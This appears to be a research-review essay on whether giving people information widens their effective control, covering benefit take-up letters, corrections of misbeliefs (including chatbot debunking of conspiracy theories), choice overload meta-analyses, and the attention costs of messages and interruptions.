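The College Board's lists were also personalized, as was the aid information in the tax offices, and neither changed where people enrolled. The Medicare letter dealt with an easier choice, because most people want to pay less for their drugs and a price comparison is nearly enough to decide. A list of colleges is only the start of a process that lasts months, and the algorithm had no data on whether a student wanted to study engineering or live near a sick parent.

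People may also need to be told about an option more than once. *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits* (Bhargava and Manoli, 2015) reports an experiment with 35,050 Americans who had not claimed a tax credit for low earners, even though the tax authority had already sent them a notice. The credit was worth about $740 each on average. Another mailing led substantially more people to claim, and simpler wording and a more prominent statement of the benefit increased claims further. Attempts to reassure people about stigma, the effort of applying and the risk of an audit did not increase claims further. A helper therefore cannot assume that someone knows about an option just because they were once sent a letter about it.

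### Does taking up an offer show greater control?

Most of these trials measure how many people took an opportunity, but effective control concerns what people could manage to do if they wanted to. A student who reads about a distant college, thinks it over and decides to stay near a sick parent has gained an option, yet counts as a failure in the results. In the food-assistance trial, 89% of the people who got only information did not enrol. Some of them may not have wanted assistance, while others may have wanted it but given up on the form, and the enrolment figures don't separate the two groups.

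Take-up can also rise because a message is persuasive. The HAIL packets praised students' achievements, promoted a single university and offered a free T-shirt for visiting a website. Hoxby and Turner's packets, which described many colleges and recommended none, are a better test of whether students gained control. A more direct test would be to ask people what they wanted before sending the message, then check whether more of them got it.

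People may also be turned down for an option they have just learned about. The HAIL offer raised the share of students who applied by 42 percentage points but the share admitted by only 18 points, so more than half of the extra applications ended in rejection. The university's admissions staff had worried about giving students false hopes.

Whether an offer helped people also depends on what happens after they take it up. Chalkbeat (2019) describes another trial of a letter about college. By the second year, the effect had halved and was no longer statistically significant, because many of the students had dropped out. The savings from the Medicare letter lasted for several years, but an earlier version of the study by Kling and colleagues found little effect on people's wellbeing beyond the money.

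HAIL has the longest follow-up. In 2021, Dynarski and colleagues predicted that the offer would raise the share of students with a bachelor's degree by 7.9 percentage points after four years and 7.4 after five. In *Degrees of Mobility* (2026), Burland, Delaney and colleagues found a rise of 4 points after four years and none after six. Most of the students who changed their choice because of the offer would otherwise have gone to a less selective four-year college and, it seems, eventually finished a degree there.

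But the offer did change where students got their degrees. Those who received it were 12 percentage points more likely to graduate from a highly selective college. *Degrees of Mobility* projects that students whose choice of college changed will earn 18% to 25% more, based on the colleges they attended. The University of Michigan notes that the researchers could not measure earnings directly.

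## What happens when mistaken beliefs are corrected?

A correction has to change a false belief before it can change a decision. A tenant whose lease wrongly says they must pay for repairs has to notice the correction, believe it over a signed document, remember it when the boiler breaks, see that it applies, and be able to take the matter to the landlord or the inspectors. If any of these steps fails, they still pay for the repair.

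Small losses at each step add up. If four in five people got through each of the five steps, only about one in three would get through all five. Most experiments measure just one or two steps, which partly explains why some researchers find that corrections work well and others find that they change little.

### Do people notice corrections and believe them?

Many corrections never reach the people who need them. In the weeks before the 2016 American election, fewer than half of the people who visited an untrustworthy news site also visited a major fact-checking site. Nyhan (2021) reports in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* that only 3% of people who read a false or dubious article that fact-checkers had covered also read the fact-check. Experiments usually avoid this problem by showing participants the correction.

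For years, though, many journalists thought the main obstacle was that people refuse to believe corrections, or even react by believing the false claim more strongly. They got this idea largely from *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010), in which American students read a mock news story where President Bush defended the Iraq war. One version also described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the invasion. Among conservatives, 64% of those who read this correction thought that Iraq had had such weapons, compared with 32% of those who didn't. Among other students, the correction lowered the figure from 22% to 13%.

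Nyhan and Reifler called the conservatives' reaction a "backfire effect". They suggested that people who argue hard against unwelcome information can end up with more reasons for their original view. But the sample included only 33 conservatives, so the effect depended on a handful of students. When they repeated the experiment a few months later with a simpler story and question, the correction made conservatives *less* likely to believe the weapons had existed.

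Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, then ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people on 52 issues, including polarised ones where backfire seemed most likely. None of the corrections backfired. They significantly improved beliefs on 85% of the issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives, according to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018). An earlier version of the study covered 36 issues and found one case of backfire, again about Iraq's weapons. Poynter (2016) reports that it disappeared when the correction was worded more simply.

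In a later joint experiment by the two pairs of researchers, correcting a claim Donald Trump made about crime made people's beliefs more accurate, whichever candidate they supported. Nyhan now calls backfire effects "extremely rare in practice".

A helper therefore has little reason to withhold a correction for fear of strengthening the mistaken belief. But not everyone who reads a correction accepts it. The reviews Nyhan cites find that corrections improve accuracy moderately and have a smaller effect on beliefs about real-world politics. These estimates may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect.

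### Corrections from a chatbot

In a conversation, a helper can respond to one person's reasons for a belief instead of giving everyone the same correction, as a news story does. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked more than 1,000 people to describe a conspiracy theory, then had the AI model GPT-4 Turbo argue against it with those who believed it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and about a quarter of participants went from believing it to doubting it, according to Nautilus' *Conspiracy Theorists Can Be Deprogrammed* (2025). The effect was still there two months later. By contrast, a 2023 review of 25 studies had found that most earlier ways of changing such beliefs didn't work.

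Some commentators thought the chatbot succeeded because people talking to a machine don't feel they are arguing with an opponent. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes a test of this idea by Boissin, Costello and colleagues. They had 955 people discuss a dubious belief with another model, GPT-4o, for two rounds. They told some people they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert", whom 45% of that group later described as human. They also varied whether the chatbot sounded conversational.

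On a scale from 0 to 100, belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points and belief in other unsupported ideas by about 6. Neither the label nor the tone made a measurable difference. In another follow-up, described in Nautilus, the researchers set up the conversation as a contest, telling people that the AI would try to change their mind and asking them to try to change the AI's. This worked just as well.

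If the label, the tone and the announced purpose don't matter, the arguments themselves probably account for most of the change in belief. Boissin told Dolan that earlier corrections often failed because they were incomplete or too generic. She thinks a person with the same knowledge could probably do about as well as the chatbot, but would struggle to gather so much relevant evidence during a conversation.

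These results may not extend to every source or belief. Boissin's team still planned to test a chatbot that people had reason to distrust. Kerem Oktar, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, told Nautilus that information alone should be less likely to change a belief that ties someone to their family, religion or political group. A chatbot can also persuade people with inaccurate claims. The researchers had set up the chatbots to dispute a belief the person had just written down, so the trials don't show whether an ordinary assistant would correct a mistake unprompted.

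### How long does a correction last?

In April 2011, Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate to counter the claim that he was born outside the United States. The share of Americans who believed he was born in the country rose immediately, but by 2012 it had returned to its earlier level. According to Nyhan, corrections like this don't last mainly because their effect fades with time and because politicians and the media keep repeating the false claim.

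Corrections about less heated subjects fade too. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) reviews economic experiments that give people a fact and measure what they then believe and do. Some report a *learning rate*, which is how far people move from their old belief towards the new figure, as a share of the gap between the two, beyond any change among people who did not see the figure. For example, someone who expects house prices to rise by 2%, sees a figure of 6% and then expects 3% has a learning rate of 0.25.

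In an experiment on house prices, the learning rate was 0.18 at first and 0.13 two months later. In another, on recession risk, it fell from 0.32 to 0.13 within two weeks. In a third, on inflation, about half of the initial effect remained after two months.

A learning rate below 1 can reflect reasonable caution rather than stubbornness. People in the recession experiment read a professional forecast, and forecasters are often wrong, so it made sense for them to move their beliefs only part of the way toward it. The drop in the learning rate over the following weeks is harder to justify, since the forecast was no less reliable than when people first read it. Some of them may have come across newer information, but many probably forgot the forecast. A helper can make up for forgetting by repeating the correction when the person is about to decide.

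### When does a new belief change a decision?

Information usually changes beliefs much more than it changes attitudes or behaviour, according to Haaland and colleagues. In one experiment they describe, information about income inequality made people 12 percentage points more likely to believe that it had increased, but left their views on policy largely unchanged. In another, people became much more pessimistic about poor children's chances of moving up the income ladder, but their policy preferences hardly changed on average.

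A correction can succeed without changing someone's opinion. Someone can learn that inequality has risen and still want the same taxes, because they care more about something else or don't think taxes would help. Nyhan points out that people also fit new facts to their politics, for example by changing whom they blame.

Some beliefs affect hardly any choices. A person who stops believing that NASA faked the moon landings gains almost no new options. But someone who stops believing that drug companies are hiding a cure may now accept a treatment that works. The average fall in conspiracy belief combines both kinds.

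Beliefs about what other employers pay directly affect the choice of whether to change jobs. *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options* (Jäger, Roth and colleagues, 2024) compared what German workers expected to earn elsewhere with estimates based on colleagues who had lost their jobs and moved to other employers. Workers whose pay would change by 10% if they had to move expected a change of only 1%. They seemed to assume that other employers paid about the same as their own. As a result, workers in low-paying firms were too pessimistic about their pay elsewhere, in some cases by about 10 percentage points.

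Jäger and colleagues ran an online experiment in 2022 with 2,468 full-time employees. Everyone saw a chart of their own pay and their guess about the pay of similar workers, and about half also saw the true average. Seeing the true figure raised what people expected to earn elsewhere by about 5 points for every 10 points by which they had underestimated the pay of similar workers.

Some of their plans also changed. The researchers estimate that expecting pay elsewhere to be 10 points higher makes people 2.6 percentage points more likely to say they will quit, compared with an average of about 23% among those who did not see the true figure. It also makes them 4 points more likely to say they will ask for a raise. But the researchers asked about these plans at the end of the same survey and did not check what people later did. The experiment also left out the roughly 27% of recruits who failed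 its attention checks, so it provides little evidence about people who skim.

In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers gave people the national median wage for their occupation, which barely changed what they expected to earn elsewhere. The 2022 version had more effect. It gave people an average for workers of the same occupation, age, gender, education and region, and displayed it more prominently. Because the researchers changed both the figure and its display, we can't tell how much each contributed.

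### Mistakes about what other people think

A false belief about other people's opinions can stop someone from doing what they privately favour. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied this in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final say on whether their wives take a job. They brought together 500 young married men from Riyadh in groups of 30 from the same neighbourhood. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but on average the men guessed that only 63% of the others in their group agreed.

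The researchers showed half the men the true figure for their session, then let every man choose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had seen the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of those who had not. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated other men's support, which suggests that the correction made the difference, not just being reminded of the subject.

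Three to five months later, 16% of the men who had seen the figure said that their wife had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others. For job interviews, the shares were 6% and 1%. For wives who had such a job, they were 9% and 7%, a difference that could easily be chance. The husbands reported all these figures, and the researchers could not include about a quarter of the original men in the follow-up.

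The correction also lasted better than the news about Obama's birth certificate. At the follow-up, the men who had seen the figure thought 57% of their neighbours supported women working outside the home, while the others thought 44% did. One likely reason is that few people contradicted it. In another survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, many men said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and their beliefs about it were the most mistaken.

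In this experiment, correcting one person's belief gave someone else more options. A woman who wants a job but whose husband wouldn't let her take one can't change that by learning more herself. In a second experiment, the researchers worked with a survey company that told some female job-seekers how many young married men supported women working outside the home. The women could choose between making survey calls from home and interviewing people in shopping malls for 20% more pay. The message raised the share who chose the malls from 18% to 33%, and the share who turned up for that work from 15% to 26%.

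A single survey question can't capture a whole social norm. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students in Riyadh, largely reproduces the gap between actual and perceived support, but it finds markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects the family. A woman who learns that 82% of men support her right to work still doesn't know how her in-laws will react if she takes a job while her children are small.

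### When people believe a correction but cannot act on it

In 2001, most boys in the Dominican Republic left school at about 14, after the last compulsory year. In *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling*, Jensen asked 2,250 boys in their last compulsory year what they expected to earn as adults. They thought finishing secondary school would raise their pay by about 9%. In a survey of working men, the difference was 41%.

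Most of the boys said they knew about earnings mainly from people in their own community, where they might have met few men who had finished school. Jensen calculates that, given what the boys believed about earnings, the average boy would have expected to earn about 11% more over his lifetime, in present value, by leaving school at once, even if school had no direct costs.

At a randomly chosen half of the schools, interviewers read the boys the true averages and repeated them. Four to six months later, these boys thought finishing secondary school was worth 765 pesos a month, compared with 418 pesos among boys at the other schools. The true difference was about 1,300 pesos, so the boys who had heard the figures still greatly underestimated it.

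Over the next four years, the boys who had heard the figures completed about 0.2 more years of school on average. They were more likely to finish secondary school (32% compared with 30%), but this difference was not statistically significant.

The effect on schooling differed by family income. Boys from the poorer half of families changed their beliefs almost as much as the others, by 344 pesos compared with 386. But they gained almost no extra schooling (0.04 years), while the better-off half gained 0.33 years. These results fit Jensen's suggestion that poorer families could not afford to keep a boy in school or borrow the money to do so, though he advises some caution because he had not designed the experiment to compare the two groups.

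Those boys may not have been able to stay in school. A grant might have helped, and the earnings figures would then have given them a reason to use it.

| Study | What people believed | Estimated truth | Effect on beliefs | Effect on plans or actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen | Finishing school raises pay by 9% | 41% | Expected gain of 765 pesos a month instead of 418 | 0.2 more years of school |
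| Bursztyn and colleagues | 63% of men in the session support women working outside the home | 87% | Months later, estimate for neighbours of 57% instead of 44% | 32% chose the job service instead of 23% |
| Jäger and colleagues | Pay would change by 1% after a forced move | 10% | About 5 points for every 10 points of error about similar workers' pay | Plans to quit up 2.6 points for every 10 points of extra expected pay |

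### Corrections that bring bad news

From the corrections about pay and public opinion, people mostly learned that an option was better than they had thought. People can also learn that an option is worse, which may help them plan but may also make them try less.

Suppose a tenant wants some rent back for weeks without heating. They think a $1,000 claim has an 80% chance of success, when the real chance is 20%. The landlord offers $300 to settle. The tenant refuses because they expect the claim to bring in $800 on average, but it really brings in $200 on average. If someone tells them the real odds, they take the $300, and their chance of getting some money back rises from 20% to 100%.

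Suppose instead that the landlord offers nothing and filing the claim costs $50. The claim is still worth making, because it brings in $150 on average after costs. But if the tenant hears the odds and concludes that there's no point, their chance of getting any money back falls from 20% to zero. The same accurate correction that gives the first tenant more effective control therefore leaves this one with less. A tenant who understands the odds and decides that the money isn't worth the trouble hasn't lost any control, since they could still file if they changed their mind.

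Bad news about one option can lead people to put more effort into another. Much of what the boys learned from Jensen's figures was that leaving school early paid less than they had thought. Compared with boys at the other schools, they lowered their estimate of what they would earn without secondary school by 284 pesos a month, but raised their estimate of what they would earn with it by only 82. They then stayed in school slightly longer, which was a better alternative for those who could afford it.

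Some of the German workers also got bad news, because they had overestimated what similar workers earned. When they saw the true figure, they lowered their expectations of pay elsewhere. If the estimates of Jäger and colleagues apply equally in both directions, these workers became less likely to plan to quit or ask for a raise. Staying could save someone from moving to a worse job, but not asking for a raise could cost them money, because a raise may be worth asking for even when other employers pay no more.

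A mistaken belief can push people towards something they want. Jensen cites research from 1990 which found that people overestimated the risk of lung cancer from smoking and smoked less as a result. An accurate figure would let smokers weigh the risk properly, but it could also weaken the resolve of those who want to quit and rely on fear to do it.

The tenant example suggests two ways for a helper to make bad news more useful. The helper can give the odds as a number, because a tenant who hears that a claim is "unlikely to succeed" may think it's hopeless, while one who hears "one in five" can weigh those odds against the $50 fee. The helper can also mention the best remaining option at the same time, so that a tenant who gives up on the claim knows what to try instead.

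## Do more options make people choose worse?

A helper who tells someone about another option also gives them a longer list to choose from. Psychologists call it *choice overload* when a longer list leads people to choose nothing, choose badly or end up less satisfied. The best-known evidence comes from a jam tasting.

For *When Choice Is Demotivating*, Iyengar and Lepper (2000) displayed either 24 or 6 exotic jams on a table at the entrance to an upscale grocery store. About 60% of passing shoppers stopped at the larger display, compared with 40% at the smaller one. Everyone who stopped got a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand. Of those who stopped at the smaller display, 30% used the coupon to buy a jar, compared with 3% at the larger one. Overall, about 12% of passing shoppers bought jam when the table held 6 jams, and about 2% when it held 24.

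In a laboratory experiment, people chose from either 6 or 30 exotic chocolates. Those with 30 to choose from enjoyed making the choice more, but also found it more difficult and frustrating. They then rated their chocolate 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 among those who had chosen from 6. As payment for taking part, 12% of them took a box of chocolates instead of money, compared with 48% of those who had chosen from 6. In another experiment, people wrote worse essays when they had more topics to choose from.

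Retirement saving seemed to follow the same pattern. Iyengar, Huberman and Jiang found in 2004 that the more investment funds an American company offered in its 401(k), a workplace retirement plan, the smaller the share of its employees who joined. But companies that offer more funds may also differ in pay or in the kind of people they employ, so this doesn't show that offering fewer would raise enrolment. Scheibehenne and Todd later ran an experiment in which 191 people saw either 6 or 63 mutual funds, and the number of funds made no measurable difference.

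### Attempts to repeat the result

Scheibehenne repeated the jam study in an upscale German supermarket with 504 people, about twice as many as in the original, and found no overload. Greifeneder found none with exotic chocolates in the laboratory, and Scheibehenne found none with jelly beans. These experiments differed from the originals in small ways, including the country. If changes this small can remove the effect, a helper can't assume that a list of legal remedies or drug plans will produce it.

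*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) then combined 63 conditions from 50 experiments with 5,036 people. The small menus averaged 7 options and the large ones 34. The paper measured each effect in standard deviations, where a positive number means people did worse with the larger menu. The effect was 0.77 in the original jam study and 0.88 in the chocolate study, but the average across all 63 conditions was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12.

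The results varied much more than chance would explain. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Scheibehenne and colleagues estimated, about 30% of situations would produce an overload effect of at least 0.2, and about 26% would produce a benefit at least that large. But much of this spread comes from a few extreme experiments. Without the six highest and six lowest results, the share of variation that chance could not explain fell from 68% to 22%, while the average stayed at zero.

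Published experiments showed more overload than unpublished ones, by 0.27 on average, and later experiments showed less than earlier ones. Both patterns suggest that striking early results were easier to publish than duller later ones. In real shops, sales sometimes rose when retailers cut the number of products, but in many cases they fell or stayed the same.

The size of the large menu did not predict how much overload people experienced. This fits poorly with Heitzig and Potham's model, in which the chance of a mistake grows with every option added. Real people can cope by taking the first option that is good enough, accepting a default, or ruling out everything above a certain price.

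### When do long menus cause trouble?

Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, looked for the conditions under which long menus do harm. They combined 99 observations covering 7,202 people and found four factors that make overload more likely. The tenant with the broken boiler can illustrate each:

- *Choice set complexity* is how hard the options themselves are to rank. If one legal remedy is the fastest, the cheapest and the most likely to work, the tenant can easily pick it from a list of twenty. If every remedy is best in a different way, each new one brings another trade-off.
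- *Decision task difficulty* is how hard the situation makes it to choose. A tenant who must file a claim before the office closes has less time for each remedy on a longer list.
- *Preference uncertainty* is how unsure people are about what they want. A tenant who only wants heat can skip every remedy that leads to a refund. One who can't decide between a repair, a refund and a new flat has to consider them all.
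- *Decision goal* is what the person is trying to do with the list. A tenant who is only finding out what remedies exist has less trouble with a long list than one who must pick a remedy today. Overload is also more likely when people are keen to save effort.

Several researchers have varied one such condition within a single experiment. The table uses effect sizes that Scheibehenne and colleagues collected. Positive numbers again mean overload.

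| What the researchers varied | Menu sizes | Effect in the easier condition | Effect in the harder condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether people had an ideal chocolate in mind | 4 and 16 | −0.36 | 0.72 |
| Whether one feature or six described each pencil | 6 and 30 | −0.12 | 0.81 |
| Whether people choosing a chocolate had to hurry | 6 and 30 | 0.08 | 1.21 |
| Whether people decided to buy jelly beans before or after picking a kind | 10 and 50 | −0.67 | 0.22 |

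In three of the four experiments, people in the easier condition did better with the longer menu. The estimates are imprecise because the experiments were small. For example, only 21 people chose chocolates in a hurry, so the true effect for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.1.

The experiment in the last row suggests that it helps to decide whether to act before comparing the options. Gao and Simonson, who ran it, thought that people who first decide whether to buy consider how attractive the whole range is, which tends to improve with size. People who first pick an option compare the options with one another, and the best ones are hard to tell apart in a large range.

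Two other conditions matter for a helper. Mogilner, Rudnick and Iyengar found that a longer list lowered satisfaction only when the options weren't sorted into categories. In an experiment on giving to charity, people suffered from a long list when they knew they would have to justify their choice, as people choosing for a family or an employer often must.

### Why the two analyses disagree

An average can hide opposite effects. In the first row of the table, the effects for the two groups of chocolate-eaters are −0.36 and 0.72, and their average of 0.18 is far from both. Chernev and colleagues had already made this objection in 2010, when they accused Scheibehenne and colleagues of treating unlike cases as comparable.

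Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2011), in *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010), Choice overload*, answered by leaving out every condition in which people had clear preferences, had expertise or were short of time. The average for the remaining 56 conditions was 0.04. So people who know what they want benefit from longer menus, but people without clear preferences are not reliably worse off with them. When they also left out their own experiments, the average rose to 0.14. The confidence interval still included zero, but a small average harm to people without clear preferences remains possible.

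Chernev and colleagues found a significant overall effect once they took the four factors into account. This is consistent with an average effect of zero across all the experiments, because overload can occur under some conditions and be absent or reversed under others.

The two teams also used different evidence. The 2010 analysis drew on 13 journal articles and 16 unpublished manuscripts, while Chernev and colleagues took their 99 observations from 21 articles. If their sample left out more of the unpublished studies that failed to find overload, it would make overload look stronger.

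McShane and Böckenholt (2017), in *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload*, reanalysed Chernev and colleagues' data with a more detailed statistical model, which accounted for the tendency of results from the same paper or the same group of people to resemble each other. They found that overload varied substantially with the four factors and with the outcome measured. Chernev and colleagues had concluded that satisfaction, regret, putting off a choice and switching to another option were interchangeable measures of overload, but the later result is a reason to report them separately.

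Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, tried to explain why experiments on choice overload give conflicting results. They start from the idea that adding options helps up to some number and then does harm. Most experiments compare only two menu sizes, too few to trace this curve, but Zhang and Xu found a way to look for it across many experiments at once.

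Suppose a shopper's satisfaction rises by one point with each option up to the best number and falls by one point with each option after it. The best number is 6 for a newcomer and 20 for an expert. Going from 2 options to 4 raises both shoppers' satisfaction by two points, and going from 24 to 26 lowers both by two. Going from 10 to 12 lowers the newcomer's satisfaction by two points but raises the expert's by two. When the best number differs between people or situations, experimental results should therefore differ most for medium-sized menus.

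Other explanations predict different patterns. If the same number of options were best for everyone and some people cared more about menu size, experiments should agree most near that number, where an extra option makes little difference to anyone. If longer menus always helped some people and always hurt others, disagreement shouldn't peak for medium-sized menus either.

In Chernev and colleagues' data, the results differed most when the two menu sizes averaged between 10 and 12. Zhang and Xu take this as strong evidence that overload exists and that the best number of options depends on the circumstances. That dependence would also explain why Scheibehenne and colleagues found no link between overload and menu size, since no single best number would fit all their experiments.

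Their method rarely gave false positives in simulations, and leaving out one study at a time hardly changed the result. However, it assumes that experiments with medium-sized menus were otherwise much like the rest. If several of them were unusual, they could produce the same peak. Some factors have no evidence in the middle of the range. For example, no experiment on decision task difficulty used two menus averaging between 6.5 and 16 options. The range from 10 to 12 options is only where experiments disagree most, so a helper shouldn't treat it as the ideal length for a list.

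### Does a longer menu lead to a worse choice?

Most of these experiments did not measure whether people chose well. Many counted how many people chose nothing, which people may do because comparing the options is too much work, because they prefer what they already have, or because they expect something better to come along. Not choosing also matters more in some cases than in others, since a shopper who leaves without jam can come back tomorrow, while a tenant who puts off choosing a remedy past the deadline loses it.

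Satisfaction can fall even when the choice was good. People expect more from a larger range, so the same chocolate may disappoint them. They may also mix up how they feel about the chocolate with how they felt while choosing it. Even after picking the best option, people can regret the ones they turned down, and a longer list usually contains more attractive options to turn down.

Neither meta-analysis measured how well people's choices served what they wanted, which is the outcome most relevant to effective control. Scheibehenne and colleagues combined results on satisfaction, whether people chose anything, how strongly they preferred their choice and how much they consumed. Chernev and colleagues used data on satisfaction or confidence, regret, putting off a choice, switching, which of two menus people preferred and which kind of option they picked. An average effect near zero on these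 measures doesn't show that people choose as well from long menus as from short ones.

Choices of drug insurance are easier to score than choices of jam, because researchers can work out what each plan would cost a given person, whereas only the person eating the jam can say which is best. In the Medicare trial by Kling and colleagues, a letter comparing plans lowered people's predicted costs by about 5%, so many of them would not otherwise have chosen their cheapest plan. But everyone in that trial faced a long list, so it doesn't show whether they would have chosen better from a shorter one. Bundorf and Szrek studied the number of Medicare drug plans directly in 2010, and the 2011 reply lists their work among studies that had trouble finding overload, although the researchers seem to have expected it.

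The essay experiment comes closer to measuring quality because someone judged the finished work. But people with more topics may have written worse essays because they were less motivated, rather than because they picked the wrong topic. Scheibehenne and colleagues also cite experiments in which people made less informed choices when they faced more information. By those researchers' measure, the features describing each option add more to the load than the number of options does. A helper may therefore do more harm by adding three columns of features to a comparison table than by adding a row for another option.

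Choice quality can also be scored either by how often people pick the best option or by how good their choices are on average. Suppose three drug plans would cost someone $1,500, $1,800 and $2,100 a year. They pick the cheapest 80% of the time and otherwise pick one of the others at random, so they pay $1,590 on average. A helper then adds two plans, and the longer list lowers their chance of picking the cheapest to 50%, with the rest of their picks still random. If the new plans cost $1,200 and $1,700, the person pays about $1,490 on average, so they pick the best plan less often but save about $100. If the new plans cost $1,700 and $1,900, they pay about $1,690, because the extra options make mistakes more likely without offering anything better.

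### Adding one more option

The large menus in the 2010 analysis had about 27 more options than the small ones. If adding that many does no harm on average, fear of overload is a weak reason for a helper not to mention one remedy the person has never heard of. This is clearest for someone like the tenant at the start, who knew of no way to get the boiler repaired.

Adding an option also makes less difference to how long a list seems when the list is already long. The Academy of Marketing Science's *What Drives Perceived Variety*, which summarises a 2025 meta-analysis by Mejía, notes that people easily see the jump from 5 options to 10 but not the one from 150 to 160. Another item on a long list may therefore feel harmless, but people may also not notice it.

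An option is worth adding if it might be better for this person than the ones they already know. A remedy that is slower, more expensive and less likely to work than writing to the inspectors only gives the tenant another chance to choose badly. But the tenant could benefit from hearing about a remedy that recovers some rent, which the inspectors can't do. A helper who doesn't know the tenant's goal can say what each remedy is good for, so that the tenant can skip the ones they don't need.

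A helper has more reason to be careful about adding options when someone is in a hurry, is unsure what they want or faces options that are hard to compare. The experiments on categories and on deciding first suggest that the helper could sort the options into groups, or ask whether the person wants to act at all before listing ways to do it. In the drug-plan example, the helper could also replace the $2,100 plan with a cheaper one instead of lengthening the list.

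Zhang and Xu describe an experiment by Moser and colleagues in which 611 people chose from a web page showing between 12 and 72 chocolates. Satisfaction seemed to peak between 24 and 50 chocolates, far above the six jams on the small tasting table. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Long and colleagues, who studied overload in online recommendations in 2024, advise retailers to be cautious about recommending more products and to test which number brings the most profit. An assistant meant to give people more control would need a different test, such as asking people what they want before showing them the list, then checking how often they end up with it.

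## What does it cost people to take information in?

Under Good's theorem, information cannot leave a perfect reasoner worse off on average, but the theorem assumes that reading takes no time or effort. Real messages have an *attention cost*, which is the time and mental effort a person spends taking in a message or comparing options. Reading time is the easiest part to measure. The rest depends on what the person was doing when the message arrived, what they already knew and how many other messages they got.

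### Reading time

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most reading between 175 and 300. The often-quoted average of 300 is too high. Older people and people reading English as a second language read more slowly.

At the average speed, a 40-word message about housing inspectors takes ten seconds to read. A 600-word answer from a chatbot takes two and a half minutes, or almost three and a half for someone who reads 175 words a minute. If a tenant's time is worth $30 an hour, reading the short message takes about eight cents' worth of it. In the earlier example, the message was worth $150 to a tenant who was wrongly certain that the inspection rules did not cover their building. A city that sent it to every tenant would therefore do more good than harm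 as long as more than one in 1,800 needed it.

The same reasoning would justify sending tenants 200 such messages, about deposits, smoke alarms, recycling and so on. Reading them all would take about half an hour, but few tenants would do it, and reading time alone doesn't explain why.

### Holding facts in mind

*The Economics of Attention* (Loewenstein and Wojtowicz, 2023), a review of research in psychology and economics, describes attention as "scarce" and "rivalrous". Rivalrous means that attention given to one thing is not available for another. People also lose most of the information they don't attend to, rather than returning to it later.

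One tight limit on taking in information is working memory, the small store that holds facts while a person thinks about them. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller noted that people can repeat back about seven items in order. But an item can be large or small. The string "cellardoor" is ten items to someone who sees only letters, but two to someone who sees the words "cellar" and "door".

Suppose a helper compares three legal remedies by speed, price, chance of success and risk. A tenant new to the subject has to keep twelve separate facts in mind, which is too many. A housing lawyer already knows how each remedy works and can treat the comparison as three items. Both read the same number of words, but the tenant has to work much harder to compare the remedies.

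### Interruptions

A message that arrives while someone is busy can also make them lose their place. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) gave people a task whose steps they had to do in a fixed order. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate of errors in the order, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. Other kinds of error did not increase.

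Even a message that people don't need to answer can slow them down. In *Attention hijacked*, Fournier and colleagues had 180 students name the colour of words on a screen while phone-style notifications popped up. Each notification slowed the students' thinking for about seven seconds. The delay was longest for students who believed the messages were their own, but someone else's messages or just a moving blur also slowed students down. Dolan (2026) reports in *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications* that the students got more than 100 notifications a day on average. If 100 notifications arrived during demanding work, they would slow a student for about 12 minutes a day.

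The time people need to recover from an interruption seems to depend heavily on how much of their task they have to reconstruct. In the short laboratory task described in *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, people needed only about half a second extra to resume. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research finding that programmers need 10 to 15 minutes to recover when fixing bugs and 30 to 60 minutes when working on a program's overall design or security.

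Better timing can make information easier to take in. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) cites a two-week study of 18 people using an AI assistant. They accepted identical suggestions three times as often at moments they considered appropriate, such as after they had expressed frustration, as they did in the middle of a task. In another study it cites, 24 programmers were 17% more efficient when help came at natural pauses. But when suggestions came too often, programmers began to wait for the AI instead of trying to solve problems themselves.

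In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), four of the ten players who tested an AI helper for a game disliked its unprompted interruptions, although they rarely objected to the advice itself. One said it commented on every change before they had finished making changes.

Waiting for people to ask for information can disrupt their work too. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity* also cites a study of 17 programmers which found that interrupting oneself can be more disruptive than an interruption from outside. Someone who stops to search for a fact may therefore lose more time than someone who gets it from a helper at the right moment.

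### How one message crowds out another

People who get many messages pay less attention to each one. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which doctors' acceptance of computer alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit.

Suppose a doctor acts on a single alert half the time, and each extra alert cuts the chance of acting on any given alert by 30%. With n alerts, the doctor acts on an average of n × 0.5 × 0.7ⁿ⁻¹ of them.

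| Alerts in one visit | Chance of acting on each | Average number acted on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 35% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 17% | 0.69 |
| 6 | 8% | 0.50 |
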